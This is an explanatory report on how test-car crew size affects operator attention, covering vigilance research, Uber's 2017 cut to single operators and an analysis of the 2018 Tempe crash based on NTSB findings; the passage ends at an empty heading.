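# Crew Staffing of Autonomous Test Cars and Operator Attention

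## What does the crew of an autonomous test car do, and why is it hard to stay attentive?

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads long before they trust them to drive alone. In a test car, an automated driving system (the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates) does the driving, while one or two employees watch it and step in when it goes wrong. These employees are part of the safety design because an unfinished system makes mistakes, and a person who notices the mistake in time is often the last defence against a crash. The number of people in the car and where they sit may affect how well that person pays attention.

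Companies have mostly used three arrangements. In the first, an operator (also called a safety driver) sits behind the wheel and watches the road, while a tagger in the front passenger seat logs events on a computer. In the second, a single operator does both jobs from the driver's seat. In the third, the driver's seat is empty, and a monitor in the passenger seat has some means of stopping the car. Uber's self-driving division went from two people to one in autumn 2017. Tesla began putting monitors in the passenger seats of its Austin robotaxis in June 2025. By August 2026 it may have stopped needing them, since *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

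### The work inside the car

The most detailed account of the job comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's rules at the time required the operator to watch the road and the system's behaviour while keeping both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator also had to take over in an emergency and record anything unusual on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Uber meant the hovering posture to promote vigilance as well as to speed up a takeover.

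Any human action that overrides or stops the system is an intervention. In Uber's cars, the system switched off at once if the operator used the controls to steer, brake or accelerate, or pushed down a red knob on the centre console. Operators have to judge when to intervene. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* reports that Argo AI, which was developing self-driving technology for Ford, taught its drivers a "no heroes" policy, under which they were not to let the car get too close to trouble just to see how it would cope. Uber expected its operators to handle an emergency themselves only when a collision was imminent, which leaves less time to recover from a moment's inattention.

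Uber tried to make logging easy. The operator could tag an outside event (such as a stopped school bus), an odd action by the system, or an equipment fault. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. After each takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, one for a hazardous situation and one for a harmless one, and the operator was supposed to press one if possible. The operator pulled over or finished the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor.

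When there were two people in the car, the tagger did most of this work on a laptop, following the car's planned path and annotating events. Axios described such crews as typical of the industry in 2018. Companies usually limited each turn in the driver's seat to about two hours, and the two people often swapped jobs.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | Who logs | Who can steer | Who can brake or stop the car |
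|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person crew | Operator, and the tagger when not looking at the screen | Tagger | Operator | Operator |
| Single operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Passenger-seat monitor | Monitor | Monitor, if anyone in the car does | Nobody in the driver's seat | Monitor, with whatever stop control the company provides |

The tagger has no steering wheel or pedals. Uber's cars had a red knob between the front seats that switched the self-driving system off, but this only handed control to the operator, who still had to steer or brake. In practice, a tagger who sees a hazard has to tell the operator, who then has to hear the warning, look and react. A passenger-seat monitor can act without going through an operator but has fewer ways to respond, since stopping the car is sometimes the wrong response to a hazard that a driver would steer around.

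### Why attention fades

All three arrangements require someone to watch for rare events for hours, a task psychologists have studied since the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, despite extensive training and every reason to try hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the same problem in tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

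Mackworth tested how well people stay attentive during a task that is mostly waiting. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times every twenty minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first thirty minutes and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered completely.

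People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Shalev calls the drop in Mackworth's data drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent in the first half hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, the loss is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. A two-hour stint in the driver's seat is long by comparison. Uber's rules before the crash allowed even longer stints, recommending a break after two and a half hours of sustained driving and requiring one only after four and a half.

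Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. He warned some participants that signals would become more likely when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but the warning had no effect. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came with a message urging them to try harder. This is a problem for any company that relies on telling its operators to concentrate. Waymo, Google's sister company, ran into it early on, when volunteer test drivers who had been told to pay attention often became distracted or tired anyway, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022).

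A street offers far more to look at than a blank dial, so the result may not apply to driving. In some experiments with many signal sources, detection barely declined over time, although people missed many signals throughout. The closest test is a simulator study, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, in which people watched for road hazards while automation drove. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start. They also tended to react more slowly by the end.

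Staying attentive is harder when the events to watch for are rare. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the field, lists improbable, brief or faint signals among the conditions under which the decrement is largest. Mackworth's skips came 36 times an hour. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one partly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every three to five hours at 50 miles an hour. An early test car in city traffic probably needs help more often, but the laboratory figures may still overstate how well the person in the driver's seat stays attentive.

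What exactly goes wrong in the watcher's head is in dispute. Much of the argument uses signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing something. The watcher may have become worse at telling a signal from background noise; the measure of this is d′, the distance between the average impression a signal makes and the average impression noise makes, divided by their common spread. Or the watcher may see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before responding. Gawron gives the formula for the ideal threshold, β:

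β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

In a test car the first fraction is huge because almost every moment is uneventful, and this pushes the operator towards doing nothing. A miss could kill someone, which should lower the threshold again. But the operator sees evidence for the first fraction on every mile and almost never experiences the consequences of a miss.

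*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also takes seriously the simpler possibility that after a while people stop paying attention. They look away or think about something else. This is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data. It is probably the most dangerous of the three for an operator in a moving car, because sharp eyes and a low threshold don't help someone who is looking elsewhere.

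### Why a better system is harder to watch

Operators' attention can lapse because of time on watch, but also because of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system because it has rarely failed. Complacency depends on the system's record, so it can affect an operator in the first minute of a shift, and there is no obvious reason a break would cure it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that it affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not remove it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automation for the person's attention.

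People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, as the NTSB noted in explaining the Tempe operator's conduct. Each time an operator glances away and the car stays safely in its lane, the operator becomes a little more confident that glancing away is fine. With a more reliable system, this happens more often, and the operator also sees fewer failures and so gets less practice at recognising how one begins.

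Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 miles and its operator catches 95 of them, leaving five. Engineers then reduce the errors to ten over the same distance. If the operator has become less attentive and catches only half, five still get through, and testing is no safer than before. Nobody has shown that attention falls that steeply in test cars, but a developer that measures only its system's error rate would not find out if it did.

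### What a second person might change

A second person could help the operator by also watching the road, taking over the logging, talking with the operator, and simply being present as a witness.

Human redundancy means giving the same monitoring task to more than one person, so that one catches what the other misses. If two people each miss one hazard in five, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only one time in twenty-five. But the tagger's attention is partly on a screen, and both people's lapses may well coincide on the same dull stretch of road. Before autumn 2017, the job of Uber's taggers was to follow the car's path and annotate events. According to the NTSB, the job description did not make the person in the passenger seat a redundant monitor of the road and the system until the company restored two-person crews in December 2018.

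There is a more direct reason to relieve the operator of logging. A single operator has to look away from the road to touch the tablet, even if seldom, and competing tasks make complacency more likely. However, McWilliams and Ward describe drivers of partly automated cars as underloaded, with so little happening that they lose attention, a condition known as passive fatigue. If so, a little logging might keep an operator awake. Waymo has suggested small in-car tasks, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, to check alertness during long idle periods. Unlike a tablet, a button on the wheel lets the operator keep watching the road. Other researchers, whom Gawron quotes, call underload a myth and regard vigilance tasks as demanding and draining, in which case extra work would only tire the operator further.

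Conversation could help operators stay attentive by interrupting the task, since interruptions have helped in the laboratory. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of whether a talking computer agent can relieve passive fatigue, participants were told not to chat with the safety driver during seven monotonous three-minute laps, because talking could have confounded the fatigue measurements. Conversation can also distract the operator.

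As a witness, the second crew member helps just by being present, because it is harder to watch a phone with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB described the second crew member as, among other things, a reminder of the operator's responsibilities. A colleague's presence should work best against deliberate distraction and only weakly against a wandering mind, which the colleague can't see. A monitor in the passenger seat gets none of the four benefits from a colleague, though riders in the back may provide some company.

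The tagger and the operator may each rely on the other to stay alert. A tagger who assumes that the operator is watching may stop looking up, while the operator counts on the tagger to shout a warning. Psychologists call this reduced effort under shared responsibility social loafing. Gawron calls it a sobering finding that pairs can also lose vigilance, and gives the example of midair collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to keep watch.

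### What a fair comparison would need

Finding out whether a second crew member does more good than harm would require comparing one-person and two-person crews using the same software on the same roads at the same hours. Uber's history doesn't allow this comparison because each time the company changed the crew, it made other changes that could also have affected safety. When it removed the tagger in 2017, it also introduced the tablet. When it brought back a second person in 2018, it also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, confined testing to a one-mile loop, fitted a camera that chimed when the operator looked away, and changed how the software braked and tracked pedestrians.

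Software improvements make the effect of crew size harder to isolate. A company is likely to cut its crews as its system improves, and a more reliable system itself makes operators complacent. In a simple before-and-after comparison, lapses caused by the system's reliability could therefore look like the result of removing the tagger, and a drop in crashes caused by better software could look like a benefit of the smaller crew.

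Crashes are a poor way to compare crews. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, excluding the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, which leaves very few to compare. Deliberately introducing faults would give more data, and instructors already do this on test tracks to train safety drivers. A company could randomly assign operators to ride alone or with a tagger, then record how many faults each crew caught, how quickly, and how late in the shift.

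## Why did Uber cut its test crews from two people to one in 2017?

As far as the public record shows, Uber made the change without running that kind of comparison. The best-documented reason is that it was building cars faster than it wanted to hire people to staff them, and a new tablet let the operator take over the tagger's note-taking. The company also wanted more test miles. Its new chief executive was considering closing the project, but the timing makes it doubtful that he prompted the change.

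### From a laptop to a tablet

On 20 September 2017 Uber invited reporters to its headquarters in Pittsburgh to mark a year of self-driving rides there. Aupperlee (2017) reported in *Uber unveils second generation self-driving car in Pittsburgh* that the cars had driven more than a million miles in autonomous mode and given more than 30,000 rides, always with two employees on board, but that the next generation would carry only one. Uber had moved the information on the laptop used by the second employee, the tagger, to an iPad on the centre console, which it described as a virtual driver assistant. The iPad showed whether the car was driving itself and flagged lane changes and odd traffic patterns, such as a lane that suddenly became right-turn only. Dennis Zhao, the project manager, said his team had to work out which parts of the conversation between the two employees the screen needed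 to show. Pennsylvania law required a licensed driver behind the wheel but no second person.

Uber made the switch over September and October. The operator in the Tempe crash, who had started her training as a tagger, moved to solo work on 25 October. In November, according to the NTSB, the company also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars. Within about two months, many operators went from working with a colleague, and sometimes riders, in the car to working alone.

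Operators also lost the chance to swap seats, although Uber may not have had them swap often. Eric Klug, an operator who drove reporters around that day, told Aupperlee that he spent eight or nine hours of a ten-hour shift behind the wheel.

### What the second person had been doing

After the Tempe crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab, a news site about cities, that the second crew member had only ever taken notes and that keeping the car safe had always been the job of the person behind the wheel.

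The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document for the crash investigation, gives a longer list of duties. The person in the passenger seat was supposed to identify abnormal driving, call out road signs, help with navigation and talk to the operations base. Calling out road signs requires looking at the road, so the job included at least some watching, whatever its main purpose.

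Ryan Kelley, a former operator who worked in Pittsburgh from 2017 to 2018, told CityLab that taggers also scanned the pavements for anyone about to dart into traffic, and gave the operator some stimulation on a job he found lonely and monotonous. Kelley and a former Tempe operator, who asked not to be named, both thought Uber had dropped the second person too soon. Ian Bennett, another Pittsburgh operator, said in CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018) that without a second person, it was easy to become complacent after long enough in the car.

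Kelley and the Tempe operator may have had a grudge against Uber. The company had dismissed Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes, and the Tempe operator for using his phone while the car was moving. But the Tempe operator said he was proud of his work and largely blamed the driver for the crash, so he doesn't seem to be trying to hurt the company. His phone use is also consistent with his account of how tempting it was to look away.

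Uber's account and the operators' can both be true. The company may never have asked taggers to help watch the road, and taggers may have done it anyway because they were sitting in a moving car and could see ahead. If so, Uber had a safeguard that appeared in no safety plan, and managers deciding whether to remove the tagger would have considered only the tagger's note-taking.

### Uber's reasons, and where they differ

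Uber spokesperson Sarah Abboud told WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station, that the company was building cars every day and put one person in each to make better use of the operators it had, "rather than hiring on a ton more". She added that the tablet often made the laptop unnecessary. Uber later told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had simplified tagging enough for one person to do both jobs.

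The spokesperson who talked to CityLab after the crash, however, said Uber had found after testing that it could annotate each intervention from the car's logs once the car was back at base. She presented the change as a carefully considered step towards higher levels of autonomy and did not mention saving on staff.

The NTSB found that operators working alone still had to tag events. They would not have needed a tablet for this if engineers could do all the annotation from logs. Perhaps the operator gave each event a quick label and engineers filled in the rest later. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it would also mean that the log analysis had not relieved the operator of the second job.

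It is also unclear when operators were supposed to do the tagging. Abboud said they could enter the reason for a takeover at a stop sign, at a red light or wherever else it was safe. CityLab reported that operators working alone weren't supposed to touch the screen without stopping first. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the tablet accepted simple tags while the car was moving.

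Kelley also looked at the screen because it showed what the car's sensors were detecting. He told CityLab that he liked to check whether the car had seen what he had and was going to stop. Following that display had been part of the tagger's job. Uber moved it to the centre console, which put an interesting screen within reach of a lone operator who was supposed to be looking outside.

It is uncertain how much time the tablet work took. A software engineer told Business Insider, in an investigation published in November 2018, that doing the job alone was like watching a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. That was an impression, and nobody seems to have measured the actual figure. On the Tempe car's last trip, the operator entered a tag about 19 minutes before the crash and did not touch the tablet again. This is only one stretch of driving, but it suggests that the extra work was sometimes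 very light. If so, losing a companion may have affected the operator's attention more than gaining a tablet did.

Abboud told WESA that the change did not create a safety hazard because operators went through rigorous training. At the September event, when every crew still had two people, Uber described a three-week course. It described a course of the same length after the crash, when many operators worked alone, so the length doesn't show whether Uber added any training for solo work. The NTSB records that the Tempe operator was "trained and transitioned" on 25 October but not what the training covered.

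The course was fairly practical. On a closed track, trainees encountered motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, and instructors simulated failures of the technology. Such training teaches people to recognise a hazard and react well to it, but completing it is weak evidence that they will still be watching for hazards several hours into a shift, alone, on a loop they have driven dozens of times.

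Uber still put two operators in a car when it was testing new hardware or software. New systems give operators more to record and are more likely to behave unexpectedly, so this exception makes sense whether the second person was there to take notes or for safety. But operators worked alone the rest of the time, when complacency was the greater danger.

### Who objected, and when

In March 2018, days after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber had gone ahead with the cut in October 2017 despite some employees' safety concerns. The newspaper drew on about a hundred pages of company documents and on unnamed sources. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) and Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* relay its findings.

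The newspaper also connected the cut to a reorganisation. Uber had run two groups of operators in the Phoenix area. One tested the cars in stressful situations and took over only when a crash would otherwise have followed. The other carried customers and took over early to spare them sharp turns or hard stops. Uber merged the groups as it prepared to offer a fully driverless service, and moved to one person per car at the same time.

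Just before the crash, a lead safety driver emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving division, a long list of complaints about hours, management and poor communication about what to test. According to Business Insider, the drivers' biggest complaint was the move from two people to one.

The other objection came from Robbie Miller, a manager in the division. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reported that Miller had warned of the danger days before the crash, in an email that the technology publication The Information obtained. According to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*, Miller suggested shrinking the test fleet, putting more than one backup driver in each car and letting junior employees halt testing. He left the company three days later.

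Miller wrote that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that operators had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's list of 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Uber's cars had driven at least two million miles by then, so the list implies at most one incident every 54,000 miles. Miller may have included damage that happened while a person was driving, or minor knocks that never reached the list, or he may have been wrong. His recommendation to put a second person back in the car doesn't depend on that figure.

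Both emails date from about five months after the change. They are good evidence of what some staff thought of solo crews after seeing them at work. The evidence that people warned Uber beforehand, and that it went ahead anyway, is weaker and comes from the New York Times reporting.

### The push for miles

Uber's mileage was rising fast well before it cut the crews. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reports that the cars drove around 5,000 autonomous miles a week at the start of 2017 and 22,000 by early March, as the fleet grew from 20 active cars to 43. Uber took about a year to drive its first million miles. It reached its second million by December, according to company documents seen by the New York Times, so the second million took only about three months.

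The smaller crews can explain part of the roughly fourfold increase in pace. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* notes that they let Uber log up to twice as many miles with the same two employees. The rest of the increase must have come from more cars, more operators or longer running hours.

One-person crews were attractive because the same staff could run the cars for twice as long. According to CityLab, Uber had about 400 operators and 200 cars by March 2018. If each operator worked 40 hours a week, they could run every car for 80 hours a week working alone, or 40 hours working in pairs.

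Tempe was much better staffed, with 254 operators for 40 cars. Under the shift schedule that the NTSB published, that was more than 1.6 operators per car for every hour the shifts covered, before breaks and absences. By the time of the crash, Uber could have kept a second person in many of its Tempe cars. It is less clear that it could have done so in September 2017, because it hired heavily in Arizona between then and the crash.

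Kelley told CityLab that some managers pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks, although operators had no formal mileage goals. Uber replied that operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to.

Uber's test cars still needed frequent human intervention in 2017, so their performance did not justify a smaller crew. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal report on Uber's tests in Arizona. In early March 2017, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on one Tempe loop and about 0.8 miles across the fleet. A year later, according to the New York Times, Uber was still missing its target of 13 miles. Waymo had reported almost 5,600 miles per intervention to California regulators, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had reported more than 1,200.

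These comparisons are rough because the companies drove on different roads, and Uber reasonably objected that miles per intervention don't measure the overall safety of its testing. But the gap is so large that technical progress seems an unlikely reason for the cut to one operator.

The distance between interventions also affects the operator's attention. At 25 miles an hour, an operator whose car needs help every 0.8 miles intervenes about every two minutes. If the car needs help every 13 miles, the wait is about half an hour, which is roughly when Mackworth's clock-watchers had begun to miss signals. These are averages, and some waits were much longer. The former Tempe operator said that an hour or two could pass without a takeover. Uber was removing the second crew member while trying to make the gaps between interventions longer.

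Uber also had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who took over in the summer of 2017 and, according to The New York Times, had considered shutting down the self-driving project. Business Insider, citing seven unnamed current and former employees, reported that managers feared for their very well-paid jobs and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. Its account of the managers' motives rests on those employees, but some of its other evidence was written, including a November 2017 email that set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. The employees also blamed bonuses for hitting milestones. Uber said that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them, but it acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

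Khosrowshahi's doubts probably didn't cause the cut. Uber announced it in September, soon after he arrived, and Zhao called the tablet a big design project, so work on it had very likely begun before then. The preparations Business Insider documented for the demonstration came later. They may help explain why Uber didn't reverse the decision when staff complained, because putting taggers back would have reduced its test mileage just as managers were trying to show progress.

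### What Uber knew about operators' attention

There is no record of a risk assessment of the move to single operators, or of any test of how well operators paid attention alone. The testing that Uber's spokesperson mentioned to CityLab was about whether the company could do without the second person's notes. Uber had a million miles of experience, all with two people in the car. Noah Zych, its head of system safety, told Aupperlee on the day of the announcement that a million miles is little evidence of how safe self-driving cars are.

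Uber could have made an assessment without publishing it, but its organisation at the time makes this unlikely. It had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. According to the NTSB, the head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the tablet's interface before they reached the whole fleet. It also recommended including risk management in every phase of operations and researching ways to keep operators vigilant. Some informal review may have taken place before 2017, but these recommendations suggest that the company lacked such measures.

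Uber could have studied the question with little extra work, because its test cars had cameras facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers used the footage to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they fired nine of them. That period includes several months before and after the switch to one-person crews, so Uber could have checked how many of the 18 were alone at the time.

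Even that count would have been misleading. Managers seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the tagger in the next seat was best placed to report an operator for using a phone. With the tagger gone, phone use could have risen while reports fell. Reviewing a random sample of footage from one-person and two-person crews would have avoided this problem.

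## What did the Tempe crash show about a lone operator?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe with a bicycle. The camera facing the car's lone operator, Rafaela Vasquez, showed her looking down for about a third of the drive, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of her before that night. A lone operator could evidently neglect the job repeatedly for more than half an hour without anyone noticing. The crash is much weaker evidence of how often this happened, or of whether a second person in the car would have saved Herzberg. A colleague would probably have shouted too late to stop the car, but might well have kept Vasquez off her phone.

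### The last six seconds

At 9:58 that evening the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. It was in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, doing about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
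| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; system predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to pass on the right | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; system registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
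| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because Vasquez has taken the wheel; speed 39 mph | Starts steering left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off; speed 37 mph | Brakes |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As the NTSB's report on the car's automation explains, the system also discarded its record of an object's movements whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object and did not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

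Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When a hazard called for braking harder than 0.71 g, the software paused to check that the hazard was real. The pause was also meant to let the operator take over, but the car gave no signal when it began, and Vasquez got her first warning a fifth of a second before impact.

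Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during self-driving, partly because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. With those systems off and no colleague in the car, Vasquez was the only safeguard left once the software failed.

### What Vasquez was doing during the trip

The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had been moving for 31.5 of those minutes. According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the Tempe police arrived at a similar figure, 32 percent of roughly the last 20 minutes.

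The operator's longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, along the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The five-second look that ended in the crash was not unusual for that trip. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the footage also showed her yawning and singing at times.

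Records from the streaming provider show that the operator's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59, starting about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for this, because when the stream began she had not yet spent any time watching the road that evening.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the test loop 73 times in autonomous mode and spent 152 hours in self-driving cars, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*.

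But the system Vasquez was watching was not very reliable. Uber was still missing its target of 13 miles between interventions that month, so an average 11-mile lap should have needed about one intervention. On the crash trip itself, the system had handed control back to her about 19 minutes before the end. She must have seen plenty of failures, but probably none that would have killed somebody if she had been looking at her phone. Operators may become complacent about dangerous failures even while they deal with harmless ones every day.

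Accounts also differ on what she was looking at. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, which its log contradicts, and that her personal phone was in her purse. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Before she set off, the camera had filmed her putting a phone in the bottom of the console, where it was out of view.

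A phone on the operator's right knee would be close to the console, so the direction of her gaze doesn't show whether she was looking at it. If the lawyers were right, the distraction resulted partly from the smaller crew, because the person in the passenger seat used to communicate with the operations base. Using the phone would still have broken Uber's ban on hand-held phones at the wheel.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

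The NTSB calculated when a driver would have had to brake to stop before reaching Herzberg. It used two starting points because the car was finishing a curve when the system detected her, and drivers on a curve don't usually look outside their own lane. An attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact.

The NTSB calculated that full braking had to start within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of the car entering the straight. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

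This depends on how visible Herzberg was. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and on the dashboard video she appears only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found it much brighter than it looks in the video. There was a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds. In a reconstruction by Tempe police, an officer driving the car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That test is less convincing, because the officer was driving at five miles an hour and knew what to look for.

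The NTSB's deadlines may be too strict. Both of them put the start of braking about two seconds before impact, which is roughly how long the car needed to stop from 44 miles an hour. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The stopping distance follows from the car's speed v and its braking rate a, which the police measured at 0.92 g:

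d = v² / 2a = (64.5 ft/s)² / (2 × 29.6 ft/s²) ≈ 70 feet

At 44 miles an hour, the car travelled 70 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A driver who braked fully from that distance would just have stopped in time. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the driver probably had to brake between 1.1 and 2 seconds before impact at the latest. This is consistent with Volvo's simulations of its own emergency braking, in which the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. That avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

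The operator may also have had less time than the NTSB allowed for. Marc Green, who analysed the crash for the website Visual Expert, argues that the police reconstruction ignored evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than people driving. An operator has to notice the pedestrian and then decide whether the car will react to her. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber wanted them to step in only when a collision was imminent. So even a watchful operator might have waited a second to see whether the car slowed down.

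The NTSB's conclusion still looks right. An operator watching the road would probably have avoided the crash or at least hit Herzberg at a much lower speed, though she would have had less time to spare than an ordinary driver.

### Could a colleague have warned her in time?

A second person would have had to see Herzberg, realise that the car was not going to stop, and shout. Vasquez would then have had to look up and brake. In the actual crash, she began steering about one second after she looked up and braked about 1.7 seconds after, which gives some idea of how long her part would have taken.

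Suppose a shout took half a second to bring her eyes up to the road. For her to brake 1.1 seconds before impact, the colleague would have had to shout 3.3 seconds before impact, within 0.6 seconds of the car reaching the straight. To meet the NTSB's stricter deadline, the colleague would have had to shout 4.2 seconds before impact, while the car was still on the curve.

These estimates could be pessimistic. Vasquez steered first and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg, and someone who hears "brake!" might be quicker. A colleague might also have spotted Herzberg earlier than a driver would, because a passenger doesn't need to look along the lane on a curve. But Uber's taggers spent part of their time looking at a laptop. They had also watched the car cope with many other pedestrians, so, like an operator, they could have hesitated.

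If a colleague had shouted even three seconds before impact, Vasquez would have braked 0.8 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 23 miles an hour instead of 39. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive at the lower speed. But stopping the car completely would have required an alert colleague, an immediate shout and an operator who braked without first checking why the colleague was shouting.

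### Would a colleague have kept her off the phone?

Vasquez looked down so often and for so long that anyone in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed. A colleague who wanted to stop the phone use would have had 39 minutes to do so, rather than a second or two.

She also had good reason to hide it. Uber classed using a phone at the wheel as a critical offence, punishable by dismissal, and encouraged operators to report each other. Phones were "not allowed in the left seat", according to posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe. The NTSB found no disciplinary action on her file. She received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and she worked alone for most of that quarter. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. It is hard to see how Uber could have judged her attention to the road when nobody else was in the car and nobody was watching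 the video.

No colleague ever reported the operator, even in the months when she still worked in a pair. She may have stayed off her phone when someone was with her, or her colleagues may not have minded. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) says she liked working alone at night, so she may not have missed having a second person in the car.

Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It gave nine of them more training, although the policy called for dismissal. These cases would be the best available test of whether a colleague deters phone use, but the NTSB does not break them down by crew size. If some of them date from before September 2017, a colleague in the next seat did not always prevent phone use.

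A breakdown would need to account for hours at the wheel. Only half of the people in two-person crews were in the driver's seat at any moment, while all of the single operators were. If Uber had kept the same staff on the same shifts, the same number of violations before and after the change would therefore mean a lower rate per hour at the wheel afterwards. The breakdown would also need to account for how often managers checked, but IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber could not give investigators any record of this. Uber caught 18 people, and the true number of offenders could be far higher.

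A colleague would more plausibly have prevented the operator's phone use than shouted a warning in time. This is a judgement about human behaviour, and Uber's records neither confirm nor refute it.

### What the NTSB concluded about crew size

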